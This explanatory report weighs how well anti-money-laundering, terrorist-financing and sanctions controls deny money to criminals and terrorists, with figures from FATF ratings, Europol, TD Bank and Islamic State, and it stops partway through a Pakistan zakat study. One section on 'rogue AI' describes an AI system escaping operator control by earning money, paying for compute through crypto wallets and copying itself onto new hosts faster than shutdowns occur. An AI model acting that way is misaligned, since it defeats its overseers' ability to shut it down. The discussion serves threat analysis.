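# Denying money to criminals, terrorists and rogue AI: how well financial controls work

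## What are the controls on illicit money, and what are they meant to do?

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look lawful, so that their owner can spend them without having to explain where they came from. Almost every country has laws against it, and those laws put most of the daily work on private firms. Banks, money-transfer companies, casinos and cryptocurrency exchanges must check who their customers are, watch what they do and report what looks wrong. These rules are usually called AML/CFT, short for anti-money-laundering and countering the financing of terrorism. Financial sanctions are another control, in which a government or the United Nations names a person, company or state and forbids others to deal with them.

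Both are tools of resource denial, which means weakening an adversary by keeping it from getting, moving or spending what it needs, rather than by catching or punishing it. Governments also use them for other purposes, and people who disagree about whether financial controls "work" often have different purposes in mind.

### A drug dealer's cash

Suppose a drug dealer in an American city has $300,000 in small notes. The notes are bulky, easy to steal and hard to explain. Investigators divide the laundering of such money into three stages. In placement, the cash enters the financial system, usually as a bank deposit. In layering, the money moves between accounts, companies and countries until its origin is hard to trace. In integration, it returns to the dealer as an asset that looks legitimate, such as a house or a share in a business. Launderers often skip or combine stages, but the division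 still helps show where each control should take effect.

At placement, the dealer faces KYC, or "know your customer", which is a firm's duty to establish who a customer is before and while serving them. For a person, the bank checks an identity document and asks about work and income. For a company, it has to find the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if the paperwork names someone else. A dealer with no declared job will struggle to deposit large amounts of cash under their own name, so they usually deposit it under other people's names. One common arrangement is the funnel account, which the US congressional auditor GAO describes as a bank account that collects deposits from members of a criminal network in several places. American banks must also report any cash deposit above $10,000, whether or not it is suspicious, and identify who brought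 in the cash.

The identity check depends on genuine documents. According to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment*, criminals have opened accounts with false identities that officials suspect were created with generative AI, and have laundered fraud proceeds through those accounts.

Bank staff can also ignore suspicious activity. According to the US government's account in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), one network put more than $470 million through TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the country, between January 2018 and February 2021. It made large cash deposits into nominee accounts, which are held in the names of stand-ins. Employees filed the cash reports but left out the person making the deposits. The network had given staff gift cards worth more than $57,000. Cases against insiders have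 continued, and a former New York employee pleaded guilty in January 2026, according to the IRS's *TD Bank insider pleads guilty to facilitating $2m in money laundering* (2026).

Once the money is in an account, layering begins. The Sinaloa Cartel and its rival CJNG, the two largest Mexican trafficking organisations, often hire professional launderers for this. The U.S. Treasury reports that these launderers deposit cash at institutions around the United States, move it by wire, cheque and inter-bank transfer, and send it on to Mexico. Some now hand over the equivalent in cryptocurrency as soon as they receive the cash, which shortens the process.

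The control at this stage is transaction monitoring. Software compares payments with a set of warning patterns and with what the bank knows about the customer, and staff investigate the alerts. If they find no innocent explanation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities and is not allowed to tell the customer. TD Bank chose not to monitor most cheques and many electronic transfers automatically, so 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Senior executives had ordered the budget to stay flat from year to year while profits and risks grew. One jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it.

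TD Bank is an extreme case, the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, so we can't treat its failure rate as typical. But it shows how much the system depends on private firms being willing to spend money on a task that earns them nothing.

Suspicious activity reports go to a national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The unit, which is usually not a police force, collects reports from thousands of firms, looks for links between them, and passes the promising ones to investigators. Units in different countries exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network that 24 of them founded in 1995. The exchange is patchy. Practitioners at a summit of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC) complained that the units receive reports they cannot match across borders,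 according to GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026). Filing a report does not by itself stop the payment.

A freeze bars anyone from moving an asset, but the owner keeps title to it. Confiscation, which Americans usually call forfeiture, permanently removes the owner's title, normally by court order. Authorities can freeze an account during layering if they act quickly enough, but more often they arrive at integration, when the dealer already owns the house. Buying it outright through a company helps the dealer avoid the AML checks a mortgage lender would have run. In August 2024, the Treasury finalised a rule requiring the property trade to report all-cash transfers of homes to companies and trusts. The rule is due to take effect on 1 March 2026. Authorities confiscate only a small share of criminal money, as the next section discusses.

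### Money that starts out clean

Laundering checks examine where money came from, but terrorist financing is a crime because of where the money is going, and its source may be lawful. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets standards for combating money laundering and terrorist financing. Its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) lists salaries, social benefits, savings and family support among the sources that lone attackers and small cells draw on. Such attackers and cells need little money and their spending looks ordinary, so a bank clerk who sees a customer withdraw part of a pay cheque has nothing to report.

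A large organisation that holds territory can tax, extort, kidnap for ransom and sell oil or timber, and it has to pay fighters and move money between regions. Its finances look more like those of a drug cartel or a small government than those of a lone attacker. So the same control can be almost useless against a lone attacker and still matter a good deal against the group that inspired the attack.

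FATF (2025) found that 69% of the jurisdictions assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. This figure measures enforcement, not how much money reached terrorists. A country with few cases may have few financiers or may not be looking for them.

### Listing a target by name

In an AML check, a bank investigates a payment or customer that looks odd, whereas sanctions apply to anyone named on a list. When the UN Security Council puts someone on its list for Islamic State and al-Qaida, every member state must freeze the person's assets, bar them from travelling and stop arms sales to them. A separate Security Council resolution, 1373 of 2001, provides for national and regional lists. Banks screen customers and payments against all the lists that apply to them. If a name matches, the bank must block the money even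 if the payment doesn't look suspicious.

This makes a listing much stronger than monitoring, but also easier to evade. A listing fails if the target appears under a name that is not on the list, while monitoring fails if the dealer's payments look ordinary. Both depend on KYC, because a bank has to know who is behind an account before it can match a name to the list or judge whether behaviour is unusual.

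A block that requires no suspicion can also stop payments nobody meant to stop, such as those involving charities that work in areas where listed groups operate. In June 2026 FATF (2026) amended its standard on terrorism sanctions so that the measures do not hold up humanitarian aid or supplies for basic needs, in line with an exemption the Security Council had already made.

The same adversary can face both systems at once. In 2025 the United States listed the Sinaloa Cartel, CJNG and several other trafficking groups as terrorist organisations. This let prosecutors bring charges of supporting terrorism and gave them wider forfeiture powers. Resource denial can also target goods, without involving a bank. The U.S. Treasury reports that in September 2025 officials used the wider forfeiture powers to seize 300,000 kilograms of chemicals on their way from China to the Sinaloa Cartel, enough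 to make about 190,000 kilograms of methamphetamine.

### The FATF and its standards

Most countries' rules are similar because they follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 countries set it up at their Paris summit in 1989 because they were worried about drug money. It had 16 members and issued 40 recommendations in 1990, which it extended to the proceeds of other crimes in 1996. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the members added terrorist financing to its mandate and issued eight special recommendations, followed later by a ninth. In 2012 they merged all the recommendations into a single set of 40 and added the financing of weapons of mass destruction. They extended the standards to cryptocurrency businesses in 2018.

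The FATF has 40 members, 38 of them countries or territories, and together with its regional sister bodies it covers more than 200 jurisdictions. The FATF cannot make laws, but governments write its Recommendations into national law, partly because it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere become wary of those countries.

The 40 Recommendations cover the whole path of the dealer's cash. Some require countries to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, provide for confiscation, run a financial intelligence unit, and make banks and certain other businesses carry out KYC checks, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Others deal with sanctions, company ownership, cash couriers, wire transfers, the supervision of firms and help for foreign investigators.

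Passing such laws is easier than making them work, so the FATF grades countries on both. In a mutual evaluation, assessors first grade the country's compliance with each Recommendation, from compliant down to non-compliant. They then grade how well the system works in practice, rating it high, substantial, moderate or low on each of eleven "immediate outcomes". A country can do much better on the first set of grades than on the second. In the FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025), Belgium is compliant or largely compliant on 33 of the 40 Recommendations, but only moderately effective on nine of the eleven outcomes. Canada's 2026 grades, on the FATF's page *Canada*, are somewhat better, with 36 Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant and six outcomes rated substantial. Neither country was rated high on any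 outcome.

| Immediate outcome | Belgium, 2025 | Canada, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding of risk, and coordination | Moderate | Substantial |
| 2. International cooperation | Moderate | Substantial |
| 3. Supervision and preventive measures: financial firms | Moderate | Moderate |
| 4. Supervision and preventive measures: other businesses | Moderate | Moderate |
| 5. Transparency of companies and trusts | Moderate | Moderate |
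| 6. Financial intelligence | Substantial | Substantial |
| 7. Laundering investigations and prosecutions | Moderate | Moderate |
| 8. Asset recovery | Moderate | Moderate |
| 9. Terrorist-financing investigations and prosecutions | Substantial | Substantial |
| 10. Keeping funds from terrorists | Moderate | Substantial |
| 11. Keeping funds from weapons proliferation | Moderate | Substantial |

Belgium's problem was mostly a shortage of staff and equipment. The assessors found that this led prosecutors to choose which laundering cases to open by how profitable they would be, which favoured cases with easily reached assets over those involving complicated networks. No authority supervised cryptocurrency firms. Countries in the current round of evaluations get a list of required improvements and three years to make them.

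Even a "high" mark would not show how much less money criminals have because of the system. Assessors look at whether supervisors inspect, prosecutors bring cases and courts confiscate, which are signs of a working system but don't measure its effect on criminals' money.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

Denying funds means stopping the dealer from spending the $300,000, or an armed group from paying for its next shipment. Success depends on what share of the adversary's money the controls stop and whether the adversary can replace what it loses.

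A more modest aim is to make crime riskier and less profitable. The dealer still gets the money through, but has to pay a launderer, wait longer and trust more people who might talk. If the launderer keeps a tenth, drug dealing pays a tenth less. Controls can achieve this without seizing any money, so their success is hard to see.

Financial controls also produce intelligence, a separate benefit that can conflict with cutting off money. Police can use payment trails to learn who works with whom, but only while the money keeps moving, so investigators sometimes ask a bank to leave a suspect's account open.

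Punishing comes after the fact. A court can jail a launderer or fine a bank long after the proceeds have gone.

The TD Bank case looks different judged by each of these aims. It was a landmark as punishment, with the bank agreeing to pay about $1.89 billion and prosecutors charging more than two dozen people. But the controls failed to deny criminals the use of the bank, since three laundering networks had moved over $670 million through it by 2023. The gift cards cost one network about 0.01% of the $470 million they helped it move. That network surely had other expenses, but the bank's own controls added very little to them.

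The ratings for Belgium and Canada suggest the same pattern, though two countries are limited evidence. Both are rated "substantial" on financial intelligence and only "moderate" on asset recovery. GCFFC puts worldwide compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and adds that nobody measures its preventive effect. Fines, convictions and reports filed are easy to count, so people tend to use them as measures of success. The sections below judge the controls mainly on whether they deny adversaries money and raise their costs, because those aims affect what an adversary can do.

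### Why the question now extends to AI

Those two aims also matter most for a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developer or operator. Software can't be imprisoned, but it needs computers to run on, and somebody has to pay for them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems able to earn their own running costs, and then to buy more computing power and copy themselves onto it, are a near-term possibility. The paper notes that such a system has no legal identity and would struggle to get a bank account, so KYC checks already hinder it, though nobody designed them for that. A cryptocurrency wallet avoids the problem, since whoever holds its secret key controls the money. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) objects that a wallet only automates payments, and that operators can still shut down the model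 or the machines it depends on. Qu and colleagues accept this for a system tied to a single host, but worry about one that can pay for new hosts faster than anyone shuts down the old ones. To judge whether financial controls could prevent that, it helps a good deal to know how well they have worked against people.

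## How much criminal money do the controls stop?

By the usual estimates, the controls stop very little criminal money. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities confiscate 1.1% of criminal proceeds, and the best-known global figures are lower. But all these estimates rest on thin data, and even an accurate seizure rate would leave out any effect the controls have by deterring criminals or making laundering more expensive.

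### Where the 1.1% comes from

For *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016), Europol asked the national offices that trace criminal assets how much their countries had frozen and confiscated between 2010 and 2014. Offices in 25 of the 28 member states replied, but only 15 offices could give a figure for final confiscations, partly because many countries' courts don't report confiscation orders to any central body.

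Europol averaged these figures, leaving out the highest and lowest, and got €38.8 million a year per country, or about 0.009% of GDP. It assumed that the same percentage held across the whole EU, which came to €1.2 billion a year. That is 1.1% of the €110 billion that illicit markets in the EU bring in each year, as estimated by the Italian research centre Transcrime. The same steps for frozen assets gave €2.4 billion, or 2.2%.

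Leaving out the highest figure makes a large difference. In every year of the survey, one office reported confiscating more than the €1.2 billion that Europol estimated for the entire EU, and in 2013 the top figure was almost €4 billion. If we put the excluded figures back, the 14 offices that reported for 2013 confiscated about €4.6 billion, over 4% of Transcrime's total. Europol may still have been right to leave the top figure out, because some offices had reported all the assets they held instead of the amount taken that year, and the largest figures could be totals of that kind.

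The estimate of proceeds matters just as much, and an error there could change the result in the opposite direction. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) pooled earlier studies in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) and put the world's criminal proceeds at $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6% of GDP. Transcrime's figure is only 0.9% of the EU's GDP. If criminal proceeds in the EU were also 3.6% of GDP, the share confiscated would drop from 1.1% to about 0.25%. Europol's survey is therefore consistent with anything from about 0.25% to about 4%, depending on choices that the data can't settle. Every figure in that range is small, but the data don't support an estimate as precise as 1.1%.

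UNODC's own estimate of the share seized is lower. It estimated that $1.6 trillion of the $2.1 trillion was available for laundering, and that authorities seized or froze well under 1% of what criminals laundered, probably about 0.2%. A good part of the gap comes from UNODC's much larger estimate of criminal earnings. Europol attributes the gap to UNODC dividing by laundered money instead of all proceeds, but that can't be the reason, because laundered money is the smaller sum and dividing by it gives a higher rate.

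Confiscation statistics also lag behind the crimes. Courts usually confiscate an asset three to six years after police froze it, and by then it may have lost value. In some countries, much of the money goes back to victims before the final judgment and never enters the figures.

Officials and researchers still rely on these estimates. The European Commission repeated Europol's estimate in a 2020 report, according to *Commission Assesses EU's Asset Recovery and Confiscation Regime* (Wahl, 2020). *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) reports that published estimates of the share of criminal money that authorities intercept range from 0.1% to 1.1%. The top of that range reflects the work of courts and police more than a decade ago.

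### A hundred dollars spent for every dollar recovered

The 0.1% at the bottom of the range comes from *Anti-money laundering* (2020) by the policy researcher Ronald Pol. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimated that the controls help authorities intercept about $3 billion of $3 trillion in criminal funds each year. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, over 100 times the amount intercepted, and pay another $8 billion in penalties. Pol asked whether the real target of the rules was legitimate business.

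Pol's recovery figure is probably not independent of UNODC's, since 0.2% of $1.6 trillion is $3.2 billion. Pol also warned that the data are poorly validated and the findings can't be definitive, but people tend to leave this out when they repeat the comparison.

Estimates of compliance costs are rough too. *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, from the free-market think tank ECAEF, gives $213.9 billion for 2020 and $274.1 billion for 2022. A commentary carried by Wired-Gov gives just over $200 billion for 2023. The apparent drop of about a quarter from 2022 to 2023 more likely reflects different estimation methods than real cuts by banks. Fracassi and colleagues use a range of $200 billion to $400 billion, from the consultancy Forrester.

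The controls also have indirect costs and at least one benefit. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's cross-border trade fell by 3.7% in the four years after the FATF evaluated it. The fall was smaller for countries whose rules had moved closer to those of their trading partners. Foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%, perhaps because investors trust a country more once it has tightened its controls.

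Pol's ratio is a fair answer to anyone who defends the rules as a way of recovering money. It is not enough to judge the whole system, because the controls are also meant to prevent crime. If they cost $300 billion a year, they are worth having only if they avert at least that much harm, and recovered assets make up about 1% of the required amount.

### Why a low seizure rate doesn't prove failure

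Nobody knows how much harm financial controls avert. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018), in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, point out that there are no credible estimates of how much money is laundered, globally or nationally, or of most of the specific harms the rules should reduce. Governments have made very little effort to find out whether any given measure works.

A seizure rate, the share of criminal money that is confiscated, can't show how much crime the controls prevent. If they deterred half of all drug dealers, and drug proceeds and confiscations both fell by half as a result, the rate would not change. The rate could also rise because police got better at tracing assets, or because crime fell while the courts worked through old cases.

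It is also unclear whether the rate is a share of proceeds or of profits. Europol uses both terms for the €110 billion, but they are very different amounts for a dealer who has to buy stock and pay couriers. If a dealer keeps a third of their takings as profit, losing 1.1% of takings means losing 3.3% of profit. Some criminal money also never enters a bank, because its owner spends it in cash or puts it straight into the next shipment.

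This critique removes the evidence of the controls' success as well as of their failure. Defenders of this very expensive system therefore need another reason to think it works, and they usually offer deterrence, intelligence or easier prosecutions.

#### Deterrence

Fracassi and colleagues argue that seizure figures leave out deterrence, meaning the crimes that people never attempt because of the rules and the extra trouble that launderers have to take. Their study is also the best available test of whether the rules have this effect.

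The FATF evaluates each country about once a decade, in an order it sets in advance. Countries make over 85% of their improvement in compliance in the three years after the report comes out. Evaluations therefore push countries to tighten controls at more or less arbitrary times, which let the researchers compare countries that had just been evaluated with countries that had not. Detection of money laundering rose by 31%, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud showed no measurable change over four years.

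The researchers warn against reading this as proof that the controls do nothing. Crime statistics are noisy, and four years is a short period. Better controls might also deter some crimes while exposing others, leaving the recorded total flat. The study measured only the effect of tightening existing rules, not what would happen if a country had no controls and a cartel could bank its takings as easily as a legal business. That might be much worse than the present situation, even if tightening the rules again achieves nothing.

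There is some evidence that enforcement changes where criminals keep their money. Fracassi and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Colombia by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, in which stricter enforcement led criminal entities to deposit less in banks, which then lent less to unrelated businesses. But the criminals may have moved their money elsewhere, in which case enforcement didn't deny it to them.

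In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, the broadest recent review of the evidence, the criminologists Nazzari and Reuter (2025) found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. They blame banks for repeatedly failing to meet their obligations, regulators for weak oversight, and rich countries for pushing everyone else to adopt the rules and then leaving out critical parts at home.

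#### Intelligence and prosecutions

The case that the controls provide intelligence and help prosecutions is stronger. Nazzari and Reuter accept that the system helps police and prosecutors act against criminal enterprises. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), they draw on American findings that suspicious activity reports give investigators of drug traffickers and human smugglers extra details or corroborate what they already have. The 31% rise in detection also supports this, although some of it may be because police paid more attention to laundering while the assessors were watching.

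Levi and Reuter (2006), in *Money Laundering*, concluded that anti-money-laundering rules help to convict some people who would otherwise have escaped, but fewer than advocates of "follow the money" methods expected. They also found that the rules make it easier for authorities to recover money, but that the amount recovered is small compared with criminals' income.

A conviction can also deny resources to a cartel if it removes the cartel's best launderer and the cartel can't easily find another. Nobody has measured how often that happens. On the evidence so far, financial controls help detectives but have no demonstrated effect on the amount of crime.

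### The controls as a tax

Controls could still hurt criminals they don't deter, by making it more expensive to launder money. We can treat this cost as a tax with two parts, the share the authorities take and the share the launderer takes.

If the authorities seize 1.1% of the dealer's $300,000 in small notes and the launderer charges 10% of the rest, the dealer keeps 0.989 × 0.90, or 89%. Doubling the seizure rate would reduce this to 0.978 × 0.90, or 88%, and cost the dealer about $3,000 more. Doubling the launderer's fee instead would cost the dealer nearly $30,000 more. The table shows the same calculation for other rates, including the 4.2% seizure rate that comes from adding the excluded offices back into Europol's figures for 2013.

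| Seizure rate | Laundering fee | Share kept | Kept from $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 2% | 97% | $291,000 |
| 1.1% | 10% | 89% | $267,000 |
| 2.2% | 10% | 88% | $264,000 |
| 4.2% | 10% | 86% | $259,000 |
| 1.1% | 20% | 79% | $237,000 |

Seizures would have to rise about ninefold from Europol's rate to cost the dealer as much as a 10% laundering fee. So if the controls raise the price of laundering even modestly, that matters more to the dealer than any plausible increase in confiscation.

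Seizures take an average of 1.1%, but the losses are uneven. Most dealers lose nothing, while a few lose their house and go to prison, which may frighten the others more than the average suggests. On UNODC's figures, about a quarter of proceeds are never laundered, so a 10% laundering fee averages 7.6% of all criminal proceeds. Confiscating a house takes it away from criminals altogether, whereas most of a fee may just move from the dealer to the launderer. That weakens the dealer but also funds a laundering business that can serve other criminals.

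Whether the tax is heavy depends on what launderers charge, and the evidence on that is the weakest in the whole subject. The 10% figure is an assumption. Levi and Reuter wrote in 2006 that only anecdotes showed how the controls affected laundering prices, and nearly two decades later Nazzari and Reuter still found no evidence of a rise. There is probably no single going rate, since some criminals need much more elaborate laundering than others. Levi and Soudijn (2020), in *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money*, discuss four conditions that affect how complex the laundering is.

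Laundering prices are so poorly recorded that a lack of evidence for an increase is only weak evidence that they didn't rise. But governments have been adding to the rules since 1990, and police have questioned many launderers in that time, so somebody would probably have noticed if fees had doubled or tripled. We would learn more about whether the controls work from a reliable series of laundering prices than from another estimate of global proceeds, and the series would surely cost less to collect than the compliance data banks already produce.

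### What good marks for the United States mean

FATF (2026) published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, after assessors visited in March. It rated the country high or substantial on nine of the eleven immediate outcomes, up from eight in *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (FATF, 2016). The new report describes the US system as "mature and highly capable" (quoted in Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). Its strengths include financial intelligence, law enforcement, asset recovery, sanctions and the supervision of core financial firms.

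The other two outcomes got the lowest possible rating. One is transparency of company ownership, which was also rated low in 2016. The other is supervision outside the financial sector, which was rated low because lawyers, accountants, estate agents and the firms that set up companies and trusts still have no comprehensive AML/CFT duties. A dealer buying a house would turn to these professionals, and Nazzari and Reuter were referring to them when they complained that rich countries had left out parts of their own system.

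The FATF put the United States in enhanced follow-up, the more intensive of its two tracks for checking on progress. This is not the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

When the FATF's members adopted the report in the autumn, the US Treasury announced that they had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. Appel (2026) took the opposite view in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, written for the trade publication Compliance Week. Both readings are reasonable, because the FATF grades eleven areas separately and a criminal needs only one of them to be weak. Good supervision of banks is less useful if a bank can't find out who owns the company opening an account.

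The way the FATF rates countries limits what can be concluded from its ratings. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the country being assessed supplies information on how well its system works and can comment on the draft report, which independent reviewers also read. The assessors then present proposed ratings to a meeting of the FATF's members. This is a sensible way to find out whether agencies are competent and busy. But Pol (2018), in *Anti-money laundering effectiveness*, objects to calling the agencies' activity an "outcome", since it is not the same as an effect on crime.

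The FATF's own experience supports Pol. According to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026), the FATF found across many countries that high compliance did not necessarily reduce illegal activity. The United States complies or largely complies with 30 of the 40 Recommendations, fewer than Belgium, but scored much better than Belgium on effectiveness. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's wealth and size were the main predictors of its compliance, so a good score partly reflects the ability to pay for many lawyers and inspectors.

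A high rating is still decent evidence that American investigators can trace and freeze the money of a target they already know about, and that prosecutors will bring the case. It is much weaker evidence that criminal money gets noticed in the first place. TD Bank left transactions unmonitored for years between the 2016 and 2026 evaluations, yet the country's overall ratings rose.

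## Does cutting off money reduce terrorism?

Money affects how much terrorism there is, at least in Pakistan, where an economist found that attacks rose when more charitable money was available to armed groups. It is much less clear that financial controls can reduce terrorism by cutting off such money. Most attacks cost so little that the attackers can pay for them whatever banks do, and the groups that need millions often raise the money in places where few people have a bank account.

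### What an attack costs

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were expensive by the standards of terrorism. Roth, Greenburg and Wille's *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a 2004 staff report to the US commission that investigated them, puts the cost at $400,000 to $500,000. About $300,000 of this passed through the hijackers' bank accounts in the United States, where they spent mainly on flight training, travel and living expenses. Banks at the time were looking for drug money and large-scale fraud, and could not have told these payments from anyone else's. The hijackers clearly weren't short of money, since they sent about $26,000 back to a contact in the United Arab Emirates shortly before the attacks.

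Al-Qaeda wasn't short of money. It raised about $30 million a year, mostly from donors in the Gulf and by diverting money from Islamic charities, and gave about $20 million of that to the Taliban, who were sheltering it. The 9/11 plot took nearly two years and used about 1% of what al-Qaeda raised in that time. The 9/11 Commission's staff concluded, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Terror on a Budget*, that if one source of funds had dried up, al-Qaeda could easily have found the money elsewhere. But their estimate of the plot's cost leaves out the training camps where al-Qaeda selected the hijackers, because the camps existed independently of the plot.

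Later attacks were much cheaper. The Washington Institute's *Follow the Money* (2008) estimates that the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed 191 people, cost about $10,000, and that the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52, cost about $15,000. According to Neumann's *The Problem With the War on Terrorist Financing*, the man who killed 86 people by driving a truck into a crowd in Nice in 2016 spent at most $300, the price of renting the truck.

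*The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) uses court documents and press reports to study how 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 got their money. These were the best documented of 110 known cells, and some of their plots failed. Oftedal estimated that three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000.

Members' own salaries, welfare payments and savings were the most common source of money, used by 58% of the cells. Crime helped fund 38%, and the same share had support from other terrorists. Only 25% had support from an international network such as al-Qaeda, and that figure includes cells with known ties to a network but no evidence of a payment. Islamic charities were involved in just two cases. 90% of the cells raised at least some of their own money and almost half raised all of it, while only two depended entirely on outsiders.

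Cells also came to rely more on their own money. None was wholly self-financed in 1994–2001, compared with 44% in 2002–2007 and 61% in 2008–2013. Oftedal suggests that the financial controls introduced after 2001 may have helped to reduce funding from abroad. That is plausible, but the sample has only five cells from before 2001, and jihadist networks were becoming more decentralised anyway. If the controls did cut off foreign money, the cells replaced it with wages and savings, which are harder for the authorities to detect.

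A shortage of money can still limit what attackers attempt. Oftedal cites two examples. The plotters who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 couldn't afford a more powerful bomb. The South-East Asian group Jemaah Islamiyah dropped plans for large attacks in Manila because it lacked funds, according to documents found at one of its hideouts in 2006. So denying attackers money probably rules out some ambitious plots. But a cheap plot can kill more people than an expensive one, as the attack in Nice showed.

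### Islamic State's income

A terrorist organisation has to pay for more than attacks. Islamic State had more expenses than most, because by mid-2014 it ruled six to eight million people in Iraq and Syria and had to pay judges, teachers and street cleaners as well as fighters. Most of the money came from the territory itself. *Caliphate in Decline* (2017), a study by King's College London's ICSR research centre and the accountants EY, found that the group's main sources of income were taxes, fees, oil, looting, confiscations and fines. It found no hard evidence that foreign donations still mattered.

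They put the group's income at up to $1.9 billion in 2014 and at most $870 million in 2016. The research company IHS Markit estimated the group's monthly income and followed the decline into 2017. Oil & Gas 360 reported its figures. The table combines IHS Markit's estimates of the fall with figures for the peak from ICSR and Neumann.

| Source of income | At or near the peak | Change from spring 2015 to spring 2017 |
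|---|---|---|
| Looting | $500 million to $1 billion from Mosul alone, 2014 | No separate figure |
| Taxes, fees and tariffs | Over $300 million, 2014 | Down 79%, including confiscations |
| Oil | $1 million to $3 million a day, late 2014 and early 2015 | Down 88% |
| Total | Up to $1.9 billion, 2014 | Down 80%, from $81 million to $16 million a month |

The level of income is uncertain. IHS Markit's $81 million a month comes to about $1 billion a year, whereas Neumann gives up to $1.7 billion for 2015. Estimates for 2017 are closer. IHS Markit's last figure implies about $190 million a year, and The Soufan Center cites a Forbes estimate of perhaps $200 million.

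Most of the fall came from military defeat. By November 2016 the group had lost 62% of its peak territory in Iraq and 30% in Syria, along with many of the people and businesses it taxed. It had also lost about 90% of its oil wells, according to Neumann. *The IS Economy* reports that air strikes hit almost all the main oilfields the group still operated. Researchers at King's College London say that Operation Tidal Wave II, a bombing campaign against oil facilities and transport that began in October 2015, also contributed. The group could repeat its windfall from Mosul only by capturing another rich city.

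We can't say exactly how much of the fall was due to military action and how much to financial controls, but we can roughly estimate the most that asset freezes could have contributed. The group's annual income fell by about $1 billion between 2014 and 2016. According to Neumann, less than $60 million in terrorist assets was frozen worldwide in 2015, counting all groups. Even if all of it had belonged to Islamic State, that would be only about 6% of the fall. In January 2016, American aircraft bombed the group's cash depots and destroyed tens of millions of dollars in one day.

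Some other financial measures probably did more than the freezes. *Counter-Daesh Financing Has Been a Convenient Distraction*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Iraq stopped paying civil servants in areas the group held and barred money changers there from official dollar auctions. Stopping the salaries cut off outside money that the group could tax, but it also hurt the civil servants. The Soufan Center points out that Islamic State was so deeply involved in local economies that destroying its income meant harming people the coalition wanted to help.

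The group had to cut its fighters' pay, and Neumann argues that the cash shortage weakened it militarily and made its ideology less attractive. This seems likely, but the group's defeats deprived it of land and people as well as money, so it is hard to tell how much the loss of money mattered by itself. ICSR warned that attacks abroad might not decline soon, because they were cheap and self-financed.

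Few groups have ever held so much territory, and many now draw on a wider mix of sources of income. FATF's 2025 update on terrorist financing covers the trade in livestock, charcoal, wildlife and precious metals, as well as crowdfunding, social media, online games and cryptocurrency. FIAU Malta's *FATF Report* (2025), a summary by Malta's financial intelligence unit, highlights that terrorlists increasingly combine digital methods with older ones, and that their financing overlaps with organised crime. A group with several sources of income can lose one and carry on. But FATF found that terrorists still use the international financial system, so controls on banks remain relevant.

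### A tax on bank deposits in Pakistan

None of this proves that more money leads to more attacks, since richer groups may attract more donations because they are already fighting more. Limodio (2022), in *Terrorism Financing, Recruitment, and Attacks*, avoided this problem by using an unusual feature of Pakistani law.

Zakat is a charitable contribution that Islam requires. In Pakistan, the government collects some of it through a 2.5% levy on bank deposits on the first day of Ramadan, the month of fasting. Only Sunni Muslims, about three quarters of the population, have to pay, and only if their deposits exceed the value of 612 grams of silver. The authorities set this threshold from the world silver price and announce it two days in advance. When silver is expensive, the threshold is higher, so fewer people pay the levy and people give more to charities directly.

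Some charities had links to armed groups. For example, Hafiz Saeed, a founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, one of Pakistan's largest terrorist groups, headed a charitable foundation until 2018. So the world price of silver, which doesn't depend on events in Pakistan, changed how much money such groups could get at a particular time of year.

Limodio first checked that donations rose. When the price of silver rose one standard deviation, from its average of $9 an ounce to $16, the average donation in Sunni areas rose from about 9,500 rupees to 10,240, or from $55 to $60. The increase was clearest among middle-income people. This fits the explanation, since the rich are above the threshold and the poor are below it whatever silver costs.

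The main comparison covers 1,750 cities in every month from 1970 to 2018, with more than 14,000 attacks. In simplified form, the equation is:

*Chance of an attack = a × (Sunni × Ramadan) + b × (Sunni × Ramadan × silver) + city and month effects*

"Sunni" is 1 for a city with a Sunni majority, 0.5 for a mixed city and 0 for the rest. "Ramadan" is 1 in the month when Ramadan begins and the month after, and 0 otherwise. "Silver" is the price of silver, in standard deviations above or below its average. The city and month effects account for years when a city is unusually violent and months when the whole country is. So *b* is the extra risk in Sunni cities around Ramadan when silver is expensive.

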